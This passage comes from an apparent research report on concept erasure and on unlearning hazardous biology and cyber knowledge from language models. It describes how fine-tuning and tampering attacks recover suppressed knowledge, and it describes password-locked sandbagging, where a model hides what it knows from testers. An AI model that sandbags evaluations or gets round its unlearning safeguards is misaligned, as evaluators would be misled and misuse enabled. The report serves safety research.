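Researchers have nevertheless made progress against nonlinear predictors. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces covariance with a broader measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between a large family of smooth functions of the representation and a similar family of functions of the attribute. In the example with groups A and B, the number has zero covariance with the group, but its square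 does not, so HSIC is above zero. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

Some earlier nonlinear methods also used such functions, but they applied a linear eraser to the functions' values, which stops only adversaries that are linear in the same functions. Obliviator instead trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the output informative about the original representation and, if labels are available, about the task. It then rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to find, and repeats the two steps many times. On fine-tuned BERT representations, the best earlier methods left gender or race predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the data set. Obliviator reduced this to about chance.

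Erasing an attribute can greatly reduce accuracy on a task when the two are related. Akbari and colleagues predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad while erasing race, for which the data set uses dialect as a stand-in. In one version of the data, half of the tweets in each mood were in African-American English. In another, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were. They erased race until their best classifier identified it only 55% of the time. Accuracy on mood fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% in the balanced data, but from 72.4% to 57.8% in the skewed data, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

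They attribute the extra loss to the difficulty of estimating HSIC from a skewed sample, but most of it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a mood classifier is right with probability $a$, whatever the dialect and the mood. In the skewed data, guessing African-American English whenever the classifier answers "happy" will be right with probability $0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$. To keep this at 55%, $a$ cannot exceed 58.3%. A classifier could do better only if its errors differed between the dialects, so this looks like the conflict between independence and separation again.

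In one trial, Akbari and colleagues used a larger network in a single step, without the rearrangement. The neural networks they trained to recover gender performed at chance, which would normally count as successful erasure, but a different type of classifier was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks could recover gender about as well as that classifier. The original representation had contained the information, but the networks had failed to learn it. For their main results, the researchers therefore trained ten classifiers of two types and reported the best.

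In October, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reported a simpler method that preserves more. It also uses HSIC to remove the attribute, but it keeps the other information by training a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased representation plus the attribute. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder that produces the erased representation can drop gender but must keep whatever else the original contained. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the erased representation and the attribute.

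On the biographies, when gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, this method kept 74% accuracy on profession. Obliviator kept 56% in its standard version and 61% when it could use the profession labels. With representations from DeepSeek, a much larger language model, the new method kept 76%. So at least part of the accuracy loss in the March results came from the method rather than the data.

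Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the attribute, then no other representation independent of the attribute could retain more of the original. Because the theorem assumes independence, it is more about how much of the original is preserved than about whether the attribute is removed. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve either condition. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem, so the evidence that nonlinear erasers work is still that the classifiers tried so far cannot recover the attribute.

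The theorem also assumes that the rest of the content is unrelated to the attribute, which is hardly true of gender and profession. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Simai and colleagues simulated a four-valued attribute that depended on one of three hidden numbers, and they varied the strength of that dependence. After erasure, a classifier predicting the attribute stayed near the 25% chance level at every setting. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third became harder to recover as its link with the attribute grew stronger, because erasure also removed the information they shared.

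### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

Both of these nonlinear methods aim for overall independence, so anyone who knows the task label may still be able to recover the attribute. He and colleagues measured how much this matters using their chest X-rays, which come from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these X-rays, 3,196 show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both. In their scenario, a hospital shares representations so that others can build detectors for a collapsed lung, but wants to hide which patients had tubes. An attacker already knows whether some of the patients had tubes, perhaps because the attacker's own clinic treated them, and trains a classifier to find out about the others.

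The researchers fitted the eraser, trained the attackers and tested them on separate groups of patients. They scored an attack by how often it ranked an image with a tube above one without, with ties worth half. On this measure, known as AUROC, chance is 50% and the diagnosis-only baseline is 88.6%. To isolate what the image adds, they also gave attackers the diagnosis and tested them only on pairs of patients who shared it. These are the results for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

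| Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Original | After LEACE | After LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all pairs | 93.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 87.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 82.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 90.7 | 73.1 | 86.5 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 91.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |

After LEACE, the attack on all pairs scored below the diagnosis-only baseline, so an auditor who relied on that comparison would have found no leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still rank 77.1% of pairs correctly. Two other models, one biomedical and one general-purpose, also leaked after LEACE, with neural-network attackers scoring 72% to 73%.

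After erasure, a linear detector of collapsed lungs lost 17.6 percentage points, while a neural network lost only 2.1. The linear detector lost so much because 88% of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score is on average $d$ higher for a collapsed lung than for a normal one, with or without a tube. Without erasure, patients with tubes would then score about $0.77d$ higher on average than those without. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so it lowers the score of every patient with a tube by $0.77d$ relative to patients without one. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube then scores only $0.23d$ above a patient with neither.

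Before erasure, the linear detector ranked an image of a collapsed lung with a tube above an image with neither in about 95% of pairs, but afterwards it did so in only 61%. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the figure fell only from 89% to 81%. Neural networks could still recover most of the information about the diagnosis, so LEACE had largely hidden it from linear models without removing it.

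### A probe that cannot fail

A common way to check an eraser is to train a linear probe for the attribute on the erased representations and see whether it performs at chance. He and colleagues did this on the same data they had used to fit LEACE, and the probe scored exactly 50% every time. That result is not evidence about leakage, because the probe could not have scored anything else. LEACE makes the group averages equal on the data used to fit it, so the best-fitting logistic regression on that data is a constant. A constant gives both members of every pair the same score, and each tie counts as half, so the result is always 50%.

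They demonstrated the problem on a larger scale with CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". In each of 85 pairs of attributes, they treated one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide, using representations from four general-purpose image models. On the data used for fitting, the linear probe scored exactly 50% for every pair and every model. On new people, linear attackers averaged 54% to 55%, and neural networks averaged 86% to 90%. Among people with the same task label, LEACE left 91% to 97% of the original leakage, measured as the attack's advantage over chance.

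Linear attackers can beat chance on new people because LEACE estimates each group's average representation from a sample, so the true averages still differ slightly after the edit. The squared size of this difference grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks as the sample grows, so it tends to be largest when representations are long and the attribute is rare. A linear probe on new data measures this error but doesn't test nonlinear attackers or those who know the task label.

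### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose a small change to LEACE that equalises the averages of patients with and without tubes separately for those with collapsed lungs and those without, rather than across all patients. The formula is the same, except that the projection $P$ now covers up to two directions, one for each diagnosis. Fitting it requires data labelled with both the diagnosis and the tube, but applying it to new images requires neither label. The result still allows imputation, since the diagnosis itself helps predict whether a patient has a tube.

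For the chest X-rays, this cut the linear detector's loss from 17.6 points to 4.2. Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis barely changed (76.7% compared with 77.1%). The new version therefore improved usefulness, but neither version stopped a neural network from recovering the attribute. The new version scores worse than ordinary LEACE on attacks across all pairs (85.7% compared with 80.4%) because it keeps the link between diagnosis and tube, so an auditor who looked only at those attacks would have preferred ordinary LEACE.

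In the main test, the linear attacker did slightly better against the new version than against LEACE (62.4% versus 60.6%), even though the new version's guarantee is meant to cover exactly this attacker. This is probably because there was too little data, as only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung and the eraser was fitted on about 100 of them. When the researchers fitted the erasers to the images the hospital would release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored near chance against the new version, at 50% and 48% for the two diagnoses, compared with 56% and 53% against LEACE. So part of LEACE's leakage comes from its objective, and more data would not remove it.

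A method that other researchers had proposed specifically for chest X-rays made tubes easier to detect. It takes the average difference between the representations of images with and without a tube, and subtracts it from the representation of every image with one. Because most patients with tubes have collapsed lungs, much of this difference reflects the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the subtraction therefore shifts those with tubes by a large, constant amount, which makes them easier to pick out. After the subtraction, neural-network attackers' scores rose from 88% to 94% on RAD-DINO representations and from 80% to 95% on those of the biomedical model BiomedCLIP.

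On the face data, erasing within each label helped when the task and attribute were strongly associated. For the third of task-attribute pairs with the strongest association, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused on pairs of people who differ in the hidden attribute. For the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 task-attribute pairs, the improvement failed the significance test that He and colleagues had specified in advance. They could, however, predict LEACE's loss for linear classifiers from the original representations, with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a hospital could estimate beforehand whether ordinary erasure would cause too large a loss.

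The medical evidence covers one attribute at one hospital, and the faces are only a stand-in for sensitive data. He and colleagues tested only linear erasers and do not offer a nonlinear one that works within each diagnosis. They recommend that anyone concerned about neural-network attackers develop such an eraser or rely on controls outside the representation, such as restricting who may download the data and what recipients may do with it.

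## What it means for a model to be ignorant of hazardous knowledge

The attackers in the chest X-ray study wanted to know one thing about particular patients, whereas someone who attacks the biology assistant wants to learn how to make a pathogen and doesn't care which question gets the answer. A definition of ignorance therefore has to cover anything such a person might try. Two simpler definitions are inadequate because a model that holds all the dangerous knowledge can satisfy both.

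### Silence and low test scores

In the first sense, the assistant is ignorant if it doesn't answer hazardous questions. Developers can achieve this without removing any knowledge, by training the model to reply "I don't know" or by installing a filter that blocks certain answers. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when the only concern is what users see. But it only suppresses the knowledge, which the model still holds but doesn't show under ordinary prompts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used chatbots to work on biology problems. Despite the chatbots' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which is useful for both research and harm.

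Under the second definition, a model is ignorant if it does no better than chance on a test of the knowledge. On WMDP's four-choice questions, chance is 25%. But a model that works out the right answer and then picks a letter at random also scores 25%. A developer could train a model to do this unless the prompt contains a password. A tester without the password would then conclude that the model was ignorant, while anyone with the password could still get all the knowledge. A score far below chance doesn't show ignorance either, because if a model never picks the right option, a user can find it by elimination.

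Asking more questions would not solve the problem. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) constructs two models with identical outputs on both forbidden and ordinary material, but one step of further training gives one of them more forbidden ability than the other. Someone who can fine-tune the models can therefore detect a difference that their answers don't reveal, so the definition has to specify what the attacker can do.

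### A definition with a budget and a reference

Let $M$ be the model, $K$ the hazardous knowledge, $\mathcal{A}$ a class of elicitation methods and $b$ a budget. Let $\mathrm{Succ}_K(a, M)$ be the average score, from 0 to 1, that someone achieves on tasks requiring $K$ by using method $a$ on the model. Finally, let $\mathrm{Ref}_K(b)$ be the best score that anyone could achieve on the same budget with some agreed reference in place of $M$. Then $M$ is ignorant of $K$, up to a margin $\gamma$, if

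$$\mathrm{Succ}_K(a, M) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ref}_K(b) + \gamma \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ that costs at most } b.$$

A model is ignorant of hazardous knowledge if no permitted attack within the budget gets noticeably more out of it than people could get without it. If people could score 0.30 without the model and the margin is 0.05, a single attack that scores 0.40 shows that the model is not ignorant. This definition is new to this report.

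Somebody has to decide what belongs to $K$. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget how to make bombs has to lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. That is a policy question, so it cannot be answered from the training data.

The class $\mathcal{A}$ and the budget $b$ describe the attacker. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) considers one attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model and read its replies, and another who has downloaded the weights. The second may fine-tune the model on at most 400 examples from the forget set, for at most 150 steps. Few claims of successful unlearning are meaningful without such limits. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) argues that a good result on a standard benchmark shows only that a method suppresses behaviour "under restricted conditions",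 and that developers should state which attackers they have in mind.

A budget is necessary because an attacker with unlimited resources could teach virology to any network. The reference would then do as well as the model, and every model would count as ignorant. If the budget allowed only one direct question, a model that knows virology but refuses to answer would also count as ignorant. Budgets between these extremes are informative, but a result for one budget doesn't carry over to a larger one.

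Comparison with a reference model subtracts the knowledge that the attacker supplies. Li, Wang and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold: an attack succeeds if it raises the forbidden score above a set value while leaving the model usable. That suits their goal of stopping a released model from learning forbidden material later, but it doesn't measure what the model already knows. In one experiment, they took a model that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors, applied several unlearning methods using other facts about the same authors, and then fine-tuned it on the unseen facts. A measure of how readily the model reproduces those facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. Under a threshold of 0.2, say, both models would fail, although neither knew the facts before the attack. A reference model fine-tuned on the same facts would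 have improved too, and only the difference between an unlearned model and the reference could count as prior knowledge.

The formula uses the reference's best score across all methods, even if the model's score comes from a different method. Otherwise, a model that revealed an answer only in French would seem dangerous compared with a reference that revealed the same answer only in English.

Guardedness has a similar structure, but uses a class of predictors instead of attacks and a constant guess instead of the reference. A constant guess would be too strict a reference for ignorance, because an educated person who knows nothing about weapons can often rule out a silly option in a multiple-choice test, and so can a model that has never read about them. Testers also can't confirm ignorance with a shortcut like checking for equal averages. They can disprove it by finding one attack that works,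 but if all their attacks fail, someone may still find a better one.

### A model that never saw the texts

One candidate for the reference is a model trained without the hazardous material. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning in this way and use the word "untraining" for data deletion. Let $S$ be the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ the set of all the training examples that capture the unwanted concept or behaviour. In the notation used for data deletion, they require

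$$U(A(D), S, D) \;\text{ to be indistinguishable from }\; A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

The definition of data deletion has $S$ in place of $S^{\text{full}}$ on the right-hand side. For hazardous knowledge, a developer may supply only 5,000 virology papers, but the target is a model that has seen no text on the subject.

This is a demanding standard. They leave "indistinguishable" open, but suppose it has the same meaning as for data deletion, with the numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. An attack is a computation that starts from the weights, so if the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of weights, any attack must do nearly as well on either. If $R$ is the model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, then

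$$\mathrm{Succ}_K(a, M) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathrm{Succ}_K(a, R) + \delta,$$

where the scores are averages over repeated runs of training and unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attack that scores 30% on the reference can score at most about 33% on the unlearned model. This holds for every attack and every budget. The standard also forbids the unlearned model from knowing much less than the reference, which a developer worried about weapons would hardly mind.

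It is also hard to check, because a developer can rarely list every relevant text or afford to retrain a large model. For some abilities the reference is not even well defined. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model may learn from so many different examples that no natural subset is responsible for it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses much the same standard under the name "oracle model", for a model trained on data from which someone has perfectly filtered everything directly related to the unwanted ability. (Confusingly, its "reference model" is the original one, which still has the ability.)

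### A person without a model

A developer worried about misuse may care less about how the assistant compares with another model than about whether it makes anyone more dangerous. The reference for a person using the assistant is then the same person with the same number of hours, a library and an internet connection, but no model.

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference for models that had undergone no unlearning. They gave novices up to 13 hours for each of the hardest biology tasks. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with results for experts, novices with models also did better than experts with only the internet. By this standard, the models were far from ignorant. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not making full use of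 them. A trial with human users can therefore underestimate the left side of the formula, which concerns the best attack, not the average user.

The result depends heavily on the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The models do very well on written tests of biology, yet they would count as ignorant by these figures because they added nothing to what a person could do. The trial mostly shows that the novices lacked more than knowledge. Only nine people finished, too few to exclude a doubling of the success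 rate, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied success by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both trials used models from around mid-2025, and current models probably help more. This reference also changes over time. If someone posts a dangerous protocol online, an assistant that could already recite it then counts as "ignorant" of it, because a person can now find it without help.

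### Knowledge that follows from ordinary science

The two references can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an assistant is ignorant. Suppose a dangerous conclusion $C$ follows from two ordinary facts, $A$ and $B$, that appear in every biology textbook. A developer perfectly removes all trace of the papers that state $C$, so the assistant now matches a model that was never trained on them. Both models have still learned $A$ and $B$, and if both can reason well, both can work out $C$. Say that a skilled attacker gets the right answer 60% of the time from either. The assistant is ignorant compared with the model reference, but it is exactly as dangerous as that model. If a novice without a model would get the answer only 10% of the time, the assistant fails the comparison with a person by 50 percentage points.

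The first verdict is the right one for data deletion, but it gives little assurance of safety if $C$ is how to make a pathogen more contagious. For hazardous knowledge, comparing the model with a person suits the purpose better, though comparing it with another model is useful for checking whether a removal method worked.

Some researchers also aim to prevent an unlearned fact from being deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the unlearning of a fact "deep" if the fact can't be deduced from what the model still knows using a stated set of rules, and "superficial" otherwise. For example, a model that has lost "Anna is Ben's grandmother" but still holds "Anna is Carl's mother" and "Carl is Ben's father" has unlearned the fact only superficially. There is usually more than one way to block the deduction, so the paper also defines a minimal version of deep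 unlearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

This works in theory for family trees, where forgetting who Carl's mother is does little harm. In biology, however, doctors and students may need the supporting facts.

### Can a model lose the danger and keep the science?

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make a general argument of this kind, and other critics have pushed it further. Put together, it runs as follows:

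1. A harmful ability, such as breaking into computers, comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless.
2. Legitimate work requires the same pieces.
3. A capable model can combine them without having seen anyone else do so.
4. A developer must therefore remove some of the useful pieces, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or prevent it from making just this one combination.

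The first option removes useful knowledge, and the second ruins the model. The third requires the network to learn an odd exception to a general skill. Networks tend to learn simple rules, so the exception is likely to be shallow, and an attacker may get past it with a new prompt or a little fine-tuning.

This argument is more convincing for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Premises 1 and 2 are strongest for computer security, because a programmer has to understand how attacks work to write secure code. Barez and colleagues add that a model without this understanding may fail to notice vulnerabilities in its own work, so removing the understanding creates a new risk.

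A recent case also supports premise 3, although it is not a clean test. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, so the new one may have learned about attacks before Moonshot removed anything. That would explain why some ability remained, but not why the score more than doubled from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Much of the increase probably came from general improvements in coding and problem-solving.

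The best reply to the argument is that some knowledge cannot be deduced. People find out by trying which of fifty plausible conditions makes an experiment work, and the answer may appear in only a handful of papers. A model that has never seen those papers can reason perfectly and still have to guess. Critics of unlearning often concede this for rare facts that have few connections to anything else. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests how much such details can matter. In a task that required choosing particular DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often chose wrong, and participants who used the models requested the correct materials no more often than those who didn't.

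A developer has a better chance of making a model ignorant of a list of exact experimental details than of an ability such as hacking. This ignorance helps only if an attacker cannot easily look up the details and paste them into the prompt. Such ignorance may also become harder to maintain as models improve, because a better reasoner needs fewer facts to work out the rest, and a model that can run experiments may find a result without having read it.

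### Behaving like a novice

A person who knows nothing about bioweapons will write about them differently from an expert. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) base a training objective on this difference in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own estimates of how experts and novices write.

They give the original model a text about the hazardous subject, once after a prefix such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" ($c_-$) and once after a prefix that attributes it to a novice ($c_+$). The prefixes change the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word $x_t$, given the words $x_{<t}$ before it. ELM then sets a new target:

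$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})} \right)^{\eta}.$$

Words that a novice is more likely to write than an expert become more probable, and words typical of an expert become less probable. Suppose only two words are possible, a technical term with a probability of 60% and a vague one with 40%. Their probabilities are 20% and 80% after the novice prefix, and 80% and 20% after the expert prefix. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term falls to about 9%. The paper uses $\eta = 500$, so even a word only 1% less likely from the novice than from the expert loses more than 99% of its weight.

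Training pushes the edited model to match this target on the hazardous texts and to match the original model on other texts. For smaller models, a third training objective keeps the writing fluent. The edits are small, and in the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr they affect only four early layers.

Gandikota and colleagues judge the result by four criteria. "Innocence" means that the model lacks the target knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions and probes. "Specificity" means that it keeps its other abilities, and "seamlessness" that it still writes fluently when someone asks about the erased subject. "Robustness" means that it withstands adversarial attacks. These are the percentages of correct answers on four-choice questions before and after ELM, where MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge:

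| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

The hazardous scores fell to close to 25%, while general knowledge hardly declined. Linear probes trained on Zephyr's internal representations also did little better than chance in every layer. One attack automatically searches for a string of characters that, when added to a question, makes a model comply. It worked on the original models within 200 steps but failed on the edited ones even after 5,000.

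This is good evidence that the edited models behave like novices under these tests, but the training objective cannot show whether they have lost their expert knowledge. Its target comes from the original model, which needs that knowledge to identify the words an expert would choose. A network could match the target by losing the knowledge or by keeping it and using it to avoid expert words, and training rewards both equally.

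Some of the edited model's answers call a subject dangerous, which someone who had never heard of it would have no reason to do. Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that never encountered the subject, but their fluency training for smaller models includes a standard response that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more cheerful one. When they asked about the genomes of two virus families in connection with vaccine development, the edited model produced a line of nonsense and then added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue".

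Fine-tuning is a harder test. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the edited Zephyr on the original forget set, its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, and its cyber score from 27.2% to 29.4%. Since the original model scored 64.4% and 44.3%, they conclude that bringing the knowledge back is possible but difficult. Testing whether the edited model was ignorant requires a comparison with a similar model that had never seen such texts, because the forget set contains hazardous material and some of the 12.5-point rise in biology may be new learning. If that model also reached 42% after the same training, fine-tuning would have recovered nothing from the edited one. If it reached only 32%, about ten points would have come from knowledge that ELM had left in the weights. The researchers warn that a model may retain harmful knowledge that their measurements don't detect, and that erasure could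 then create a false sense of security.

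## Removing hazardous knowledge, and what attackers get back

A developer who wants the biology assistant to be ignorant can edit the finished model, as ELM does, and hope the edit removes the knowledge itself. The alternative is to keep the hazardous texts out of the training data, which for an existing model means retraining from scratch. Attackers have recovered a great deal of hazardous knowledge from edited models and much less from models that were never trained on those texts.

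### RMU

Many later papers compare their methods with one from Li and colleagues, who created WMDP. An early version, called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), pushed a model's representations of hazardous text along an "unlearning direction". The method is now called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and the direction is random. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the developer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of a vector $u$, scales the vector to length 1 and keeps it fixed.

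Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the training objective as $L = L_F + \alpha L_R$, where

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2\Big],$$

$$L_R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\Big[\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

$D_F$ is the forget set and $D_R$ the retain set. Each text $x$ consists of tokens $t$ (words or fragments of words). $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the representation of a token at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is its representation at the same layer of the original model. The forget loss $L_F$ pulls the representation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$, where $c$ sets the point's distance from zero. The retain loss $L_R$ keeps the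 representations of tokens in ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses.

If $L_F$ reached zero, a passage about smallpox and a passage about anthrax would produce identical activations from that layer onwards, so the later layers could not distinguish the two subjects, let alone select the right answer to a question about either.

The two losses also suggest why the knowledge might survive. Both depend only on the network up to the chosen layer, so training leaves every later layer unchanged. The earlier layers need only learn to recognise hazardous text and replace its representation with $c\,u$. If something disrupts that replacement, the later layers get their usual input back and can use whatever knowledge they still hold.

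*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts unlearning methods by their intended goal, puts RMU among those that accept suppression. Li and colleagues had presented RMU as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, and reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts could recover it. But they had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and applies RMU after any fine-tuning by customers, just before it offers the model to the public, so that attackers have only prompts.

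RMU also needs careful adjustment for each model. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and retained general knowledge into one score from 0 to 1. Unedited models score about 0.3. RMU raised Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but it left Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B within 0.01 of their original scores. The best value of $\alpha$ differed widely between models, so Atil and colleagues let it change during training. They also replaced the squared distances with a measure of angle. Their version beat RMU on three of the models, but on Llama it scored zero, the score for a model whose general knowledge has fallen to chance.

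### Gradient ascent and NPO

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set, by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ continues the text $x$ with $y$. A logarithm has no lower limit. However improbable the hazardous text already is, the loss can always fall further, so training goes on changing the weights until the model is bad at everything. Developers usually add a retain loss to limit the damage.

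Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) makes the loss level off. Let $r$ be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The formula that Ren and colleagues give then simplifies to

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big],$$

which cannot fall below zero. Its push on each text is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strong as that of gradient ascent. At the start $r = 1$ and the two are equally strong. With $\beta = 1$, once a text has become a hundred times less probable, NPO pushes only 2% as hard, so training largely leaves that text alone.

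Ren and colleagues classify both methods as attempts to remove knowledge, but note that methods of this kind may only suppress it. As with ELM, a model can lower either method's loss by forgetting the fact or just by avoiding the wording.

### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking in 2024, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it as the main comparison for its own approach. Circuit breaking adds small components at several layers and trains them to leave the representations of ordinary text unchanged while turning those of hazardous text at right angles to the originals. RMU specifies a target for the representations of hazardous text, whereas circuit breaking only rules out their original direction. The hope is that this scrambles them so thoroughly that no linear predictor can extract anything from them.

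An edit can put every representation at right angles to its original without removing any information. Suppose representations have two coordinates and the edit turns every $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Each vector is now at right angles to its original, so the edit meets the objective perfectly, but turning the vectors back recovers everything. Training is unlikely to find such a simple rotation, but a low loss still doesn't prove that the information is gone.

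O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. This version performed about as well overall as the one without the extra training, though it tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

### What a little further training brings back

As with ELM, hazardous knowledge that returns after further training may be newly learned. The most convincing experiments rule this out by training on material that doesn't contain the answers.

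*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reported in 2024 that fine-tuning RMU-edited models on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of their hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the models virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights after the edit.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger imagined an attacker who has some of the facts a model was supposed to have lost. They fine-tuned the model on those facts, then tested it on related ones that could not be guessed from them. Fine-tuning restored accuracy on the related facts to 88% of its level before unlearning. This design largely solves the problem with ELM's fine-tuning test.

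Hu and colleagues' *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) is slightly weaker evidence on this point. In one of its experiments, training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to produce knowledge about bioweapons again. These articles are only distantly related to bioweapons, but they could have taught the model a little of what it needed.

In 2025 Che and colleagues compared the leading methods more systematically in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using five attacks that work through the model's input and six that change the model itself. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. Circuit breaking resisted tampering best in their comparison, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it soon stopped working even under harmless fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A company that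 adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a likely explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them. An attacker then needs to change only the wrapper to recover those abilities, which would explain why so little fine-tuning is enough and why the subject of the training data hardly matters.

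ELM fared no better on this kind of test. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) erased everyday concepts such as Harry Potter and guns from a small model, Gemma-2-2b, and measured accuracy on them as a percentage of the original model's. ELM reduced accuracy to 15%, but relearning brought it back to 85%. The figures for RMU were 22% and 79%. The relearning texts were about the erased concepts, so some of the recovery may be new learning, but the pattern agrees with the cleaner experiments.

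### Putting features back into image classifiers

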